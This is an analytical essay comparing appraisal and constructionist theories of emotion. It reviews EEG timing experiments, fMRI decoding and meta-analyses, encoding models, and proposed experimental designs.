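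| Pictures, 2014 | 200–300 | 300–400 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Gambling, 2013 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 230–300 | 350–600 |
| Gambling, 2015 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 230–300 and 350–600 | 230–300 and 350–600 |

Novelty took effect before pleasantness in both picture experiments. But pleasantness took effect about 200 milliseconds later in the 2014 experiment than in the 2008 one, and well after the 2008 marker of relevance. Researchers therefore cannot combine times from separate experiments into a timeline of the whole sequence. Only comparisons within a single experiment are valid, and each experiment covers only part of the sequence.

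*Sequential Unfolding of Novelty and Pleasantness Appraisals of Odors* (Delplanque, Grandjean and colleagues, 2009) came closer to measuring closure by recording facial muscle activity and bodily reactions. Participants smelled pairs of pleasant or unpleasant odours in a recognition task, and their responses again suggested that they evaluated novelty before pleasantness. But a recognition task directs people's attention to whether a smell is familiar, which may have led them to evaluate novelty first.

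### Wins, losses and choices

In a 2013 experiment, Gentsch and her colleagues used a gambling task to study the later checks. Participants learned from feedback whether they had won and whether they had any control over the result. Winning or losing affected the EEG earlier than having control did, as Scherer would predict.

The 2015 experiment added control. In Scherer's model, control concerns whether anyone can influence an event, and power concerns whether you can. Twenty-four female students picked one of two circles on a screen, 864 times in about 50 minutes. A shape then appeared in the chosen circle. Its outline showed whether they had won or lost five centimes, and its colour showed whether they could accept or reject that outcome themselves or had to go along with the computer's decision. The researchers varied control by letting participants decide in 75 per cent of trials in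 half of the blocks and 25 per cent in the other half. At the start of each block, they told participants who would decide most of the time.

Gentsch and colleagues examined two time windows in the EEG. Between 230 and 300 milliseconds, electrodes towards the front of the head usually record a dip after bad news. Between 350 and 600 milliseconds, electrodes further back record a large wave called the P300. The researchers predicted that winning or losing would affect the dip, and that control and power would affect only the wave. They also expected power to matter only in blocks with high control, because a person can't have the power to change something that nobody can change.

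Losses did produce a deeper dip than wins, but having no choice also deepened the dip. Gentsch and colleagues acknowledge that this second result challenges the fixed sequence. They suggest that the brain registered having no choice as an obstacle before assessing it as a lack of power. The rules of the game support this explanation, because a careful player averaged 2.5 centimes on trials with a choice and zero on trials without one. But if this explanation is right, the experiment didn't separate power from goal conduciveness, so it can't show when the brain evaluates power.

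The early window may pose a second problem for Scherer. Gentsch and colleagues report no interaction there between outcome and power, meaning that having a choice did not alter the effect of winning or losing, but their statistics make this doubtful. They give the interaction an F value (a measure of an effect's size relative to random variation) of 5.91 and do not mark it as significant, yet they mark the effect of power alone as significant at 5.15. Both tests have the same degrees of freedom, and any value above about 4.3 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. Either 5.91 is a misprint or the interaction was significant. The second is plausible because the average voltages for wins and losses differed by about 0.56 microvolts when participants had a choice and by only 0.18 when they had none. If the interaction was real, knowing whether they could act changed participants' response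 to the outcome within 300 milliseconds, which fits constructionist theories better than Scherer's.

In the late window, power had a larger effect in blocks with low control, the opposite of what was predicted. Gentsch and colleagues think people may engage more when they get a rare opportunity to act. Choices were rare in those blocks, and rare stimuli produce a larger P300, as Sander and colleagues note. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because feedback that offered no choice was just as rare in the high-control blocks and did not produce a larger P300.

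The result for control seems to fit Scherer's theory better. Participants knew before each block how much control to expect, so constructionists might have expected that knowledge to influence brain responses from the start. It had no detectable effect until the late window, and even there its overall effect was marginal. However, the researchers measured each response, as is usual, relative to the average voltage in the 200 milliseconds before the feedback. This corrects for slow drifts in the recording, but it also removes any steady difference between blocks that existed before the feedback, which is how an effect of prior knowledge would appear.

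In the early window, control showed no sign of changing how people responded to winning or losing, and the correction could not have removed such a change. This is only modest evidence for Scherer, because the colour of the shape told participants on every trial exactly what they could do, which left them little reason to rely on what they knew about the block. The blocks also differed in more than control, since participants rated the high-control blocks as more pleasant and earned nearly three times as much in them.

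### Why an earlier response need not be an earlier step

Recordings from inside the brain seem to confirm the start of the sequence. Brosch cites evidence that the hippocampus and the neighbouring perirhinal cortex, which helps people recognize familiar things, respond to new objects after about 100 milliseconds. He also cites a 2010 study by Pourtois and colleagues, in which the amygdala responded to emotional stimuli after about 140 milliseconds. He considers these times "highly consistent" with the scalp markers of novelty at 95 milliseconds and relevance at 160. The times are close, but they come from different people doing different tasks. The amygdala study also measured pleasantness, not relevance to a person's concerns, so it should be compared with the scalp marker of pleasantness instead.

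Guex and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested both emotional expression and task relevance in the same patients, and found that the amygdala responded to expression first. This fits Scherer's order, which puts pleasantness before relevance to goals. But almost anyone would have predicted the result, because people have seen emotional faces all their lives and the patients had only just learned which stimuli called for a response.

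The same is true of most of the sequence, since simple checks should finish before complex ones on any theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of observing Scherer's order is 0.8 if his theory is right. A constructionist with no expectations about order would give it a probability of 1 in 24, so observing it would favour Scherer's theory by about 19 to 1. A constructionist who expects the brain to process simple features first might give it a probability of 0.5, and observing it would then favour Scherer's theory by only 1.6 to 1.

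The process also starts before researchers can detect a difference. Two evaluations might both begin 80 milliseconds after an event. If one has a strong effect on the EEG and the other a weak effect that builds up slowly, the first might become detectable at 100 milliseconds and the second at 300. With more trials or less noise, researchers could detect the second earlier, although nothing in the brain had changed. Gentsch and colleagues averaged the voltage over windows chosen in advance, so they could tell whether an effect appeared within a window but not when it began.

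Even a real difference in starting time could come from two unrelated processes. Stronger evidence would show that changing one check alters the next. The 2014 picture experiment provides some of this evidence, since the processing of pleasantness depended on novelty. To separate the theories, researchers would also have to show that pleasantness does not alter the first response to novelty, because Scherer expects influence to run forwards during the first pass, whereas constructionists expect it to run both ways from the beginning.

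In Scherer's own model, the brain repeats its evaluation, which makes the order hard to determine after the first pass. Brosch cites an estimate that it does so four to eight times a second, or once every 125 to 250 milliseconds. He adds that one group of researchers recorded bursts of activity in the amygdala at 200, 400 and 600 milliseconds while people looked at emotional pictures. The brain could have completed up to three rounds by 400 milliseconds, when Brosch places the evaluation of goal conduciveness. A marker that late may reflect a revision of earlier results rather than the next step in a single sequence.

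### The constructionist replies

In their reply to commentators, Lindquist and colleagues cite the 2008 experiments only as an example of a theory in which appraisals coordinate the whole emotional response, and they don't dispute the measurements. In their own model, the operations instead influence one another, which they call constraint satisfaction. For example, someone who is already tense is more likely to see a figure in a dark street as a threat, and seeing a threat makes them tenser. Researchers might detect the tension and the perceived threat at different times, but neither would have finished before the other began.

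Lindquist and colleagues also argue that some beliefs about timing are matters of definition. Critics had said that fMRI is too slow to separate "emotion centers", which supposedly fire immediately, from the regions that regulate them. Lindquist's group replies that nobody can test how short an emotion is. Feedback between cortical and subcortical regions also begins almost as soon as a picture appears, so it is impractical to separate an initial response from its regulation.

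This argument succeeds against the critics it was meant for, because no recording can show when fear begins if people disagree about whether the first reaction already counts as fear. But it doesn't refute Scherer's sequence. Researchers can measure whether information about a loss affects the brow muscle before information about a choice does, however "emotion" is defined. Feedback doesn't rule out the sequence either, because Scherer's checks also repeat and influence one another.

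Prediction is a more serious challenge. Lindquist and colleagues don't say when the brain forms its initial prediction, but one based on context could be ready before the event, as in the constructionist version of the shout in the street. The brain would then correct an existing evaluation instead of starting a new one, and it would need very little time to evaluate whatever the context had already settled. In Scherer's model, the brain also compares events with expectations, but this comparison is one of the checks that the event sets off.

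The experiments so far were poor tests of this idea. An unexpected picture in an oddball task is hard to predict by design, and the gamblers won and lost equally often at random. These designs allow clean measurements but leave the brain little to predict. Researchers who measure brain activity from the stimulus onward and subtract the activity before it would also miss much of an early prediction.

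### A gamble with the choice announced first

A few changes to the gambling task would make the two accounts predict different orders. Two seconds before each outcome, participants would learn whether they can refuse it. Trials without a choice would include a bonus of 2.5 centimes, so that both kinds of trial are worth the same on average. Participants would then see a plain sign for a win or a loss. The researchers would record brow and cheek muscle activity along with the EEG, and would take their baseline before participants learn whether they have a choice.

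On Scherer's account, having a choice should not affect the first difference between responses to wins and losses, only the later response. He couldn't easily explain an earlier effect by saying that participants had already assessed their power during the two-second wait, because Sander and colleagues hold that people always assess their ability to cope in relation to a specific demand, and here the demand does not exist until the outcome appears. Barrett and Lindquist should expect the announcement to change what a loss means, and so to affect even the earliest response to the outcome.

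Scherer might answer that a loss you can refuse is not an obstacle. That would preserve the order of the checks, but only by making an earlier check depend on power, which is supposed to be evaluated later. If the early responses were the same with and without a choice, constructionists could say that the experiment was too small to detect the difference. The researchers would need many more than 24 participants, and should decide beforehand how small a difference they would treat as none.

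Even clear evidence against Scherer's theory would not rule out other appraisal theories. Lazarus thought the results of a person's evaluations combine before they affect the body, so he would have predicted, like Barrett and Lindquist, that the first bodily response to a loss already depends on whether the person can refuse it.

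## Decoding emotions from activity across the whole brain

The 2012 meta-analysis examined the brain one place at a time, so it could have missed emotions that differ only in how activity in many places combines. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (2022) reports a newer search that also compared emotions voxel by voxel and found no activity specific to one emotion. Researchers who use the combined pattern have mostly managed to tell emotions apart. They use a classifier, a decoder that chooses among a fixed set of labels.

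### Training and testing a classifier

Suppose a researcher scans you while you watch 40 frightening clips and 40 sad ones. The scan for each clip becomes a list of perhaps 50,000 numbers, one for each voxel. A simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "fear" if the total is above zero and "sadness" if it is below. In training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs match the clips' labels as well as possible.

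Because there are far more voxels than clips, the algorithm can nearly always find weights that fit the training clips, even if the labels are shuffled. The classifier should therefore be judged only on clips outside the training set. Researchers usually do this with cross-validation, in which they train the classifier on all but one part of the data, test it on the remaining part, and repeat until every part has been used for testing.

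Researchers then compare the classifier's accuracy with chance. With five equally common emotions, blind guessing is right 20 per cent of the time. Chance is higher when some labels are more common than others. Kragel, Knodt and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*, had 21 people let their minds wander in a scanner and report now and then how they felt. With seven labels, chance would be 14.3 per cent if all were equally common. The researchers put it at 21.5 per cent because the participants and the classifier both chose "neutral" and "amusement" most often, so they would often have agreed by accident. The classifier matched the participants' reports 27.9 per cent of the time, which was reliably better than chance.

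The meaning of a classifier's success depends on how the test data differ from the training data. In *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*, Kassam, Markey and colleagues (2013) asked method actors to induce nine emotions in themselves, including envy, lust and shame. The classifier did well on new trials from the same actor, on actors not included in its training data, and on the same actor's response to a very different way of inducing emotion.

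If a classifier can identify emotions in new trials from the same person, it has found a repeatable pattern, but that pattern may be specific to the person. An actor, for example, might always summon sadness by thinking of the same funeral. Success on new people makes this unlikely, but if everyone watches the same clips, the classifier may be detecting features of the clips rather than emotions. *Naturalistic Stimuli in Affective Neuroimaging* (2021) gives the example of joyful scenes that are also brighter, so a "joy" pattern partly reflects the processing of light. A classifier that is trained on films and also works on music can't be relying on brightness, but it could be relying on something else that frightening films and frightening music share, such as how closely people attend to them.

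### Results from individual brains

Kragel and LaBar (2015), in *Multivariate neural biomarkers of emotional states are categorically distinct*, used films and instrumental music to induce contentment, amusement, surprise, fear, anger, sadness and a neutral state in 32 people. The classifier performed above chance (14.3 per cent) on people outside the training set and across films and music. Its accuracy rose with how strongly people reported each emotion, independently of how pleasant or aroused they felt. In his dissertation, *The Representation of Emotion in Autonomic and Central Nervous System Activity* (2015), Kragel reports that bodily measures also distinguished emotions largely independently of pleasantness and arousal.

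Because the patterns carried information about emotions beyond pleasantness and arousal, they cannot reflect only core affect. But constructionists have never claimed that core affect is enough to distinguish fear from anger. They can attribute the additional information to conceptualization, while appraisal theorists can attribute it to checks such as novelty and control.

Kragel and colleagues also applied this classifier to scans of 499 students who were lying still and thinking about nothing in particular. Evidence for the fear pattern was strongest at the start of the scan and then declined, which fits earlier findings that people are most anxious when they first enter the scanner. Students with higher depression scores spent slightly more time in the sad pattern. The researchers estimate that someone at the usual cutoff for depression risk would spend about seven minutes a day longer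 in it than someone with a score of zero. The effects are small, but the classifier can't simply have been recognizing films, because the students weren't watching any. Kragel and colleagues write that it is not yet known whether such patterns come from innate circuits, a series of appraisals or processes of construction.

Saarimäki and colleagues (2016), in *Discrete Neural Signatures of Basic Emotions*, drew a bolder conclusion from similar results. In three experiments with 48 participants in all, they used short films or mental imagery to induce up to six emotions (disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, anger and surprise). The classifier generalized between films and imagery and from one person to another. It relied most on areas that included the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus and the posterior cingulate cortex, and the researchers concluded that these areas hold specific signatures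 of basic emotions. Lindquist and colleagues had assigned many of the same areas to conceptualization.

A second experiment from this group makes the word "basic" harder to defend. In *Distributed affective space represents multiple emotion categories across the human brain*, Saarimäki, Ejtehadian and colleagues (2018) used guided imagery to induce 14 emotions. They counted six as basic and eight, such as shame and gratitude, as non-basic. Their classifier could identify 12 of the 14, including at least six of the non-basic emotions, so being decodable does not make an emotion basic.

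A conference poster, *Semantic Space Organization of Fifteen Emotional States Decoded from Task fMRI Data*, shows how much decoding accuracy depends on the material used to induce emotions. In 115 people, classifiers distinguishing 15 emotions reached 37.2 per cent accuracy when film clips had induced the emotions and 16.0 per cent when written scenarios had, compared with 6.7 per cent expected by chance. Films may arouse stronger emotions, but their sights and sounds also differ from one emotion to the next, and those differences could account for much of the gap.

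### The Bayesian meta-analysis of 2015

Wager, Kang and colleagues, including Barrett, ran the broadest test of generalization in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015). They analyzed 377 activation maps from 148 studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness. The studies used faces, films, words, memories and other material, and had over 2,000 participants in total (the article gives both 2,159 and 2,519). A pattern that recurs across such varied studies is unlikely to come from one laboratory's choice of clips.

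Their model assumes that each emotion has a set of centres in the brain, that each study's activity scatters around these centres, and that the peaks the study reports scatter around that activity. From the published peaks, the model estimated about 52 centres for anger and between 31 and 40 for each of the other emotions. It can then calculate how probable any new set of peaks would be under each emotion. The researchers gave all five emotions the same prior probability, so by Bayes' theorem the model classified each study as the emotion that made its peaks most probable. They tested it on each study after fitting it to all the others, and its average accuracy was 66 per cent, against 20 per cent expected by chance.

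| Emotion | Maps | Share of these maps that the model identified | Share of the model's choices of this emotion that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 69 | 43% | 89% |
| Disgust | 69 | 76% | 74% |
| Fear | 97 | 86% | 63% |
| Happiness | 77 | 59% | 62% |
| Sadness | 65 | 65% | 67% |

Calling fear the emotion with the clearest pattern would be a mistake, because the model chose fear too often. The two columns of percentages imply that it chose fear for more than 130 maps, although only 97 were maps of fear, and anger for about 33, fewer than half the true number. Wager and colleagues make the same point about thresholds, and add that fear researchers tend to use a narrow range of methods, which would make the maps of fear resemble one another whatever fear itself is like.

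Differences in method could also explain some of the model's overall accuracy. Ninety per cent of the fear studies used visual images and 2 per cent used recall, compared with 50 and 23 per cent of the sadness studies. The model was still 61 per cent accurate after the researchers controlled for how each study had induced the emotion. When they tried to predict the emotion without brain data, accuracy was 32 per cent using the type of stimulus and 26 per cent using the type of task. Both were significantly above chance but far below the brain model's accuracy. The researchers report these variables separately, so a combination might predict the emotion better.

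Two standard classifiers reached only 35 and 33 per cent accuracy with the same brain data, hardly better than predictions from the type of stimulus. The new model's higher score may be justified, because the model accounts for which places in the brain tend to be active together, and one of the standard methods ignores this. But the higher figure depends on one method, and it could be checked by testing the same fitted model on studies published since 2011.

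Wager and colleagues also examined how the patterns differed. No emotion corresponded to a single network. In the cortex, anger and fear resembled each other and involved the default network and networks for directing attention outwards. Disgust, happiness and sadness formed another group, with more activity in networks that respond to sudden events and to sensations from the body. The researchers suggest that the first group is oriented towards objects in the world and the second towards the state of the body. An appraisal theorist could say instead that anger and fear both involve an obstacle that somebody has to deal with now. Both interpretations came after the result. Activity in the hippocampus, cerebellum and brainstem did distinguish fear from anger, but this database, like the one from 2012, didn't record how much power people thought they had, so it can't show whether Scherer's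 coping check explains the difference.

Attempts to classify the maps as pleasant or unpleasant largely failed. This is a difficulty for both theories, since pleasantness is central to core affect and is one of Scherer's first checks. Wager and colleagues compare pleasantness to loudness, which matters a great deal to a listener even though the brain has no separate system for loud sounds. The method may also be too coarse, because published peaks leave out most of what a scanner records. Kassam and colleagues, who worked with full scans, found pleasantness among the main dimensions of their actors' brain activity.

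In the 2015 model, sadness also stood out for a striking lack of coordination between the cortex and other parts of the brain, which may conflict with later work. If sadness generally had this property, a classifier based on coordination between regions should identify it easily. *Classification of emotion categories based on functional connectivity patterns of the human brain* (2022) describes such a classifier, trained on data from 16 people listening to emotional stories. It beat chance for anger, fear, disgust, happiness and surprise, but not for sadness. The comparison is imperfect because the 2015 model measured which regions tend to appear together across studies, not how their activity rises and falls together in one person. Still, an emotion can be decodable in one dataset but not another, or in both without the same pattern recurring.

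The article's claims about theory are inconsistent. Its abstract calls the results consistent with "componential and constructionist views", and "componential" is the usual name for appraisal theories like Scherer's. Its discussion says the results don't fit appraisal theories because these imply one brain system for each appraisal, such as novelty or control, but Brosch had already rejected that implication.

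### What a successful pattern represents

Constructionists built the most successful classifier of emotion categories, and they consider its success compatible with their view that these categories have no biological essences. In *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis Does Not Provide Evidence to Support the Existence of Basic Emotions* (2016), Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett object to describing the patterns of Saarimäki's group as the "fingerprints" of emotions. They argue that a pattern that separates two categories better than chance is a statistical summary of many varied instances and need not occur in any one of them.

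Suppose that half of all instances of anger activate only region A, the other half activate only region B, and fear activates only region C. A classifier that learns positive weights for A and B can separate anger from fear perfectly. Its pattern for anger has moderate activity in both A and B, even though no instance of anger activates both. Wager and colleagues compare an emotion category to the category "dwelling", which includes both igloos and castles.

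The objection is correct, and it applies especially to their own meta-analysis, in which every map was averaged over people and trials before being entered into the model. But a summary can also describe something real in each instance. If every instance of anger activated A and B moderately, and the scanner added noise, the classifier would find the same weights and could be just as accurate. Researchers therefore can't tell from decoding accuracy whether the pattern is present in each instance or only in the average. They have to look at how the instances differ and whether the differences are more than noise.

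One way to do this is to remove the emotion labels and have an unsupervised algorithm sort scans into clusters by similarity alone. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) analysed scans of 16 people both with and without labels. Each person had listened twice to 90 short scenarios written to induce happiness, sadness or fear. With labels, a classifier was 46 per cent accurate, against a chance level of 33 per cent. Some of its successes could have come from recognizing the scenario rather than the emotion, if the two presentations of a scenario fell into different scanning runs. Without labels, the algorithm found that one cluster best described the data for eight people, two clusters for six people and three for the other two. Where there was more than one cluster, each contained a mixture of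 happy, sad and fearful trials.

Azari and colleagues had first tested the algorithm on artificial scans, in which each emotion activated its own randomly chosen regions. It sorted these better than chance even under very heavy noise, though at the noisiest setting its accuracy was only 40 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Real emotions that shared most of their regions would be harder to separate. For half of the participants, the algorithm found no groups, which could mean that there were none or that 180 noisy trials were too few to show them.

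An algorithm that sorts data by whatever varies most might fail to separate the emotions even if it worked perfectly. Applied to your holiday photographs, it would probably separate indoor from outdoor pictures rather than your sister from your brother, although both of them appear in the pictures. Azari and colleagues accept this and say that their results fit two explanations equally well. The emotion labels may name real categories whose signal is weak compared with everything else in the data, or they may cover varied instances with no common biological core.

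Two other datasets in the same article gave similar results. One contained heart measurements from 46 people, whose phones prompted them to report what they were feeling whenever their heart rate changed while they were sitting or standing still. The other contained ratings of video clips on 14 scales, including pleasantness, arousal, effort and safety. A classifier used these ratings to predict which of nine emotion words viewers had chosen most often for each clip, and was right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Clustering the ratings without the words produced three clusters, one of which mixed clips of adoration, awe, nostalgia, romance and other emotions.

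Azari and colleagues treat the mismatch as a reason to doubt the labels, but an appraisal theorist such as Scherer would have expected it. Effort and safety are close to appraisal variables, and in his theory the values of such variables can combine in any number of ways. Emotion words would then label parts of a continuous space, as "hill" and "mountain" label parts of a range of heights. You can predict the word from the height quite well, but there is no reason to expect an algorithm given only the heights to divide them where English does.

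Unsupervised methods can also find patterns that people share. In *Unsupervised classification reveals consistency and degeneracy in neural network patterns of emotion*, Doyle and colleagues (2022) had 24 people listen to unpleasant music while generating anger and anxiety in themselves. Their algorithm looked for connections between brain networks that participants shared, and for subgroups of people with connections of their own. Each emotion had a common pattern, but also subgroups that differences in reported experience did not explain. Constructionists call this degeneracy, meaning that different brain states can produce the same result. An appraisal theorist would ask what each person was angry about, since two people can report equally strong anger when one blames a thief and the other blames himself.

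### Scarantino's charge

Before most of these decoding studies existed, Scarantino raised a more general objection in his commentary on the 2012 meta-analysis. He argued that if constructionists can accept both the presence and the absence of emotion-specific networks, neither result tests their theory.

If constructionist theory is equally compatible with finding and not finding brain patterns that distinguish emotions across people and stimuli, it gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. If basic emotion theory gives finding them a probability of 0.9 (an invented figure), the success of Kragel and LaBar's classifier favours basic emotion theory over constructionist theory by 1.8 to 1.

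Lindquist and colleagues replied that finding innate, stable networks would count against their view, but finding networks that the brain assembles as needed would not.

This condition makes the theory falsifiable, but decoding studies are poorly suited to meeting the half of the condition that concerns innateness. Their participants are adults who have spent decades learning what their culture calls fear, and those in Wager's database were mostly of European descent. A pattern they all share could be inherited, or it could come from shared concepts and similar lives. A classifier trained on American adults would be more informative if it also worked on people whose language divides emotions differently. It would be more informative still if it worked on infants, though researchers would first have to agree on how to label what infants feel.

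Stability is easier to test, and the evidence goes somewhat against the constructionists. Patterns that carry over from films to music or imagery, and from one person to another, are more stable than you would expect if the brain assembled each instance of emotion afresh to suit its context. Azari and colleagues reply that such experiments use only a few stereotyped stimuli. By their count, Kragel and LaBar used four for each emotion. A classifier could learn what a few standard frightening scenes have in common and still fail to recognize fear of a tax audit. This objection is fair, and if it is right, accuracy should fall as the range of situations widens.

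Barrett has made the opposite charge against her critics, calling the "classical view" of emotion non-falsifiable in *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion* (2017), a reply to the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs. When the view's defenders fail to find the physical basis of an emotion, she writes, they divide the emotion into finer types, attribute the variation to regulation or error, or call for better experiments. She counts Scherer among these defenders because in his theory a process for appraising novelty produces a state of novelty.

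Her description fits some searches for basic emotions well, but not Scherer, who has committed to one order of checks and could turn out to be wrong about it. Dividing an emotion into finer types can also be legitimate if the theorist says beforehand where the divisions will fall.

### One emotion in different situations

If instances of fear vary systematically, the differences should depend on the situation. *Grounding emotion in situated conceptualization* (Wilson-Mendenhall et al., 2011) reports this pattern in the experiment on imagined fear and anger that Lindquist's group had cited. The imagined situations involved either physical danger or social judgement.

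In *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation*, Wang, Kragel and Satpute (2024) showed participants short videos of heights, spiders and threatening social encounters, and asked them to rate how afraid they felt after each one. The researchers then searched the brain for places where local patterns of activity predicted the ratings, and checked whether a pattern that predicted fear of spiders also predicted fear of heights. In the great majority of regions that carried information about fear, the predictive patterns depended on the situation.

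This is much better evidence against a single fear pattern than Azari's clusters are, because the classifier was given the labels and the signal was strong enough to predict fear within each situation. The weak-signal explanation therefore doesn't easily apply. Wang and colleagues conclude that, as constructionists expect, fear is more likely to involve a collection of different brain states than one pattern.

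Appraisal theorists, too, expect fear to produce different patterns of brain activity in different situations. On a cliff edge, the danger lies in what you might do, and you can usually end it by stepping back. A spider moves on its own and unpredictably, and many people find it unpleasant before they have considered whether it can hurt them. A hostile interviewer threatens your standing rather than your body and, unlike a spider, brings in Scherer's check against norms. The three situations therefore differ in agency, control, intrinsic pleasantness and the kind of goal at stake. If these evaluations drive the response, the patterns should differ even in someone who would call all three experiences "fear". The same holds for the earlier experiment, since physical danger and social judgement call for different appraisals whether you are afraid or angry.

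Without further controls, variation in brain activity across instances of fear is evidence against a fixed fear circuit, but it barely favors either appraisal or construction over the other. Some of the variation may be unrelated to emotion, because videos of spiders and of cliffs look different and draw attention to different things.

A better experiment would vary one appraisal, such as control, in the same way within each situation. Participants could imagine standing on a ledge with or without a safety rope, sitting near a spider that is in a closed jar or on their sleeve, and facing a hostile interviewer whom they can or cannot walk away from. Researchers would train a decoder to separate controllable from uncontrollable versions of two situations, then test it on the third. Less control usually means more fear, so they would have to make the controllable versions more threatening, for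 example with a higher ledge or a larger spider, until participants rated both versions of each situation as equally frightening, unpleasant and arousing. They would also present some scenes as videos and others as text, so that the decoder could not succeed by recognizing ropes and jars.

The logic is the same as for a decoder of agency trained on card games and tested on embarrassing events. Success on the third situation would favour a causal appraisal theory, but not decisively, because constructionists could treat control as another part of conceptualization.

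The experiment could also produce evidence against appraisal theories. Researchers would collect ratings of height and spider scenes on as many appraisal variables as they can, of the kind used in encoding models of brain activity. They would then select height and spider scenes that people appraise alike, keeping sights and sounds as similar as possible. If brain activity still differed as much between these matched scenes as between unmatched ones, differences in appraisal would not explain why one fear differs from another.

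## Predicting brain activity from appraisal ratings

An encoding model predicts each voxel's activity from a description of an event, the reverse of what a decoder does. Researchers can use encoding models to test whether appraisal ratings predict brain activity better than emotion labels do, or better than pleasantness and arousal.

Suppose viewers have rated 500 clips on ten appraisal variables. For each voxel, an algorithm finds a weight for each variable so that the weighted sum of a clip's ratings comes as close as possible to the activity the clip produced. A voxel may get a large weight for suddenness and almost none for blame. As with a classifier, the researcher tests the weights on clips that were not used to fit them, predicting the activity for each clip and correlating the predictions with the recordings.

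### Dividing up what the ratings explain

Appraisal ratings and emotion labels overlap a great deal, since the events that people blame on somebody are often the ones that make them angry. Variance partitioning takes this overlap into account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that appraisal ratings alone explain 12 per cent of the variation in a voxel's activity, emotion labels alone explain 10 per cent, and a model with both explains 14 per cent. Then:

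- appraisals alone can explain 14 − 10 = 4 per cent
- labels alone can explain 14 − 12 = 2 per cent
- either set can explain the remaining 12 + 10 − 14 = 8 per cent.

An appraisal theorist would attribute the 8 per cent to appraisal, on the grounds that blame produces anger. A constructionist would attribute it to categorization, because someone who categorizes their state as anger may come to see somebody as blameworthy. More clips of the same kind would estimate the 8 per cent more precisely but would not help to assign it to either theory. To shrink it, researchers need clips that show anger without blame, such as a man swearing at a door he has just walked into, or blame without anger, such as a patient who knows which surgeon made the mistake and feels only sad.

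The 4 per cent is not secure evidence for appraisal theory either. If viewers had to choose a single word for each clip, "anger" would cover both irritation and fury, and the appraisal ratings might explain extra activity only because they track how angry people were. Letting viewers rate the strength of every emotion would reduce this problem. Appraisal ratings can also correlate with what viewers see and hear. Sudden events tend to be loud, so ratings of suddenness will predict activity in the auditory cortex whether or not they have anything to do with emotion. Researchers can add loudness and brightness to the model and count only the activity that appraisals explain beyond them.

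### Stories about other people's emotions

In *Neural Representations of Emotion Are Organized around Abstract Event Features*, Skerry and Saxe (2015) compared appraisals with several rival descriptions. They scanned 22 people reading 200 short stories, ten for each of 20 emotions. Readers had to work out the emotion from the event. In one story, an airline loses Caitlin's camping gear, keeps her waiting for two nights and refuses to compensate her. In another, Naomi has been struggling at work when her company announces large payroll cuts, and the next day her boss asks her to come into his office and close the door. Online volunteers choosing from a list of all 20 emotions picked the intended one 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance.

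Another 250 volunteers supplied the ratings. Some rated each story on 38 features from appraisal theory, such as whether someone had caused the situation intentionally. Others rated how pleasant and arousing the character would find the situation, and how strongly the character would feel each of six basic emotions.

Skerry and Saxe used representational similarity analysis to compare these descriptions with brain activity. They measured how much the patterns of activity in a given brain region differed between each pair of emotions, which gives 190 distances for 20 emotions. They calculated the same distances from the ratings, so "annoyed" and "disappointed" are close together if their stories received similar scores. They then ranked both sets of distances and correlated the rankings. A high correlation means that emotions with similar ratings also produce similar activity. Because the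 method fits no weights to the brain data, a description with 38 features has no automatic advantage over one with two. The drawback is that every feature counts equally, including any that are unrelated to the region's activity.

The table gives the average correlations in two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, which people use when thinking about other minds.

| Description of the stories | Dorsal part | Middle part |
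|---|---|---|
| 38 appraisal features | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Pleasantness and arousal | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Six basic emotions | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| How often volunteers confused the emotions | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 20 emotions, all equally different | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Frequency of words in the stories | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The correlations are small partly because a single person's scan is noisy. At the group level, the correlations for appraisals rise to 0.28 and 0.21. Appraisals did significantly better than every rival in both regions, and a shorter list of ten features did nearly as well as all 38. Appraisals also had the highest correlation in most of the other regions for thinking about minds, though not significantly higher than every rival. Word frequencies did best in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

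The study is good evidence that these regions represent more than pleasantness and arousal. It does not rule out that they represent those two as well, because Skerry and Saxe included pleasantness and consistency with goals among their 38 features.

The comparison with emotion labels is weaker. In a model where all 20 emotions are equally different, joy is no closer to pride than to devastation, so almost any graded description should do better. The confusion model is graded, but only for emotions similar enough to confuse. Volunteers would seldom mistake joy for either annoyance or devastation, so their mistakes can't show which of the two is further from joy. A stronger comparison would use ratings of how much of each of the 20 emotions the character feels, but Skerry and Saxe collected such ratings for only six. *Neuropsychology* (2015), a commentary published with the study, concludes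 that attributing emotions involves many abstract features rather than a small set of categories. That conclusion is fair for a set of six, but the study doesn't settle whether a large set of categories would do as well.

Pleasantness and arousal may still organize some of what people know about emotions. In *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, Ma and Kragel (2026) had participants follow paths through a space with these two dimensions, presented as gradually changing faces or as sequences of phrases. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose and fell with the direction of the path in a sixfold pattern, like the one researchers associate with the brain's maps of physical space. The pattern carried over between faces and phrases. But Ma and Kragel built the paths from only these two dimensions, so the experiment could show that the brain can use such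 a map but could not test whether the map has further dimensions.

### Thousands of silent videos

Labels did much better in Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020), *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*. Five people watched 2,181 short silent videos once each. Viewers in an earlier study had rated the videos on 34 emotion categories, including joy, horror and aesthetic appreciation, and on 14 affective dimensions. An encoding model built from the categories predicted activity significantly better than one built from the dimensions in 368 of 370 brain regions, and the dimensions model was significantly better in none.

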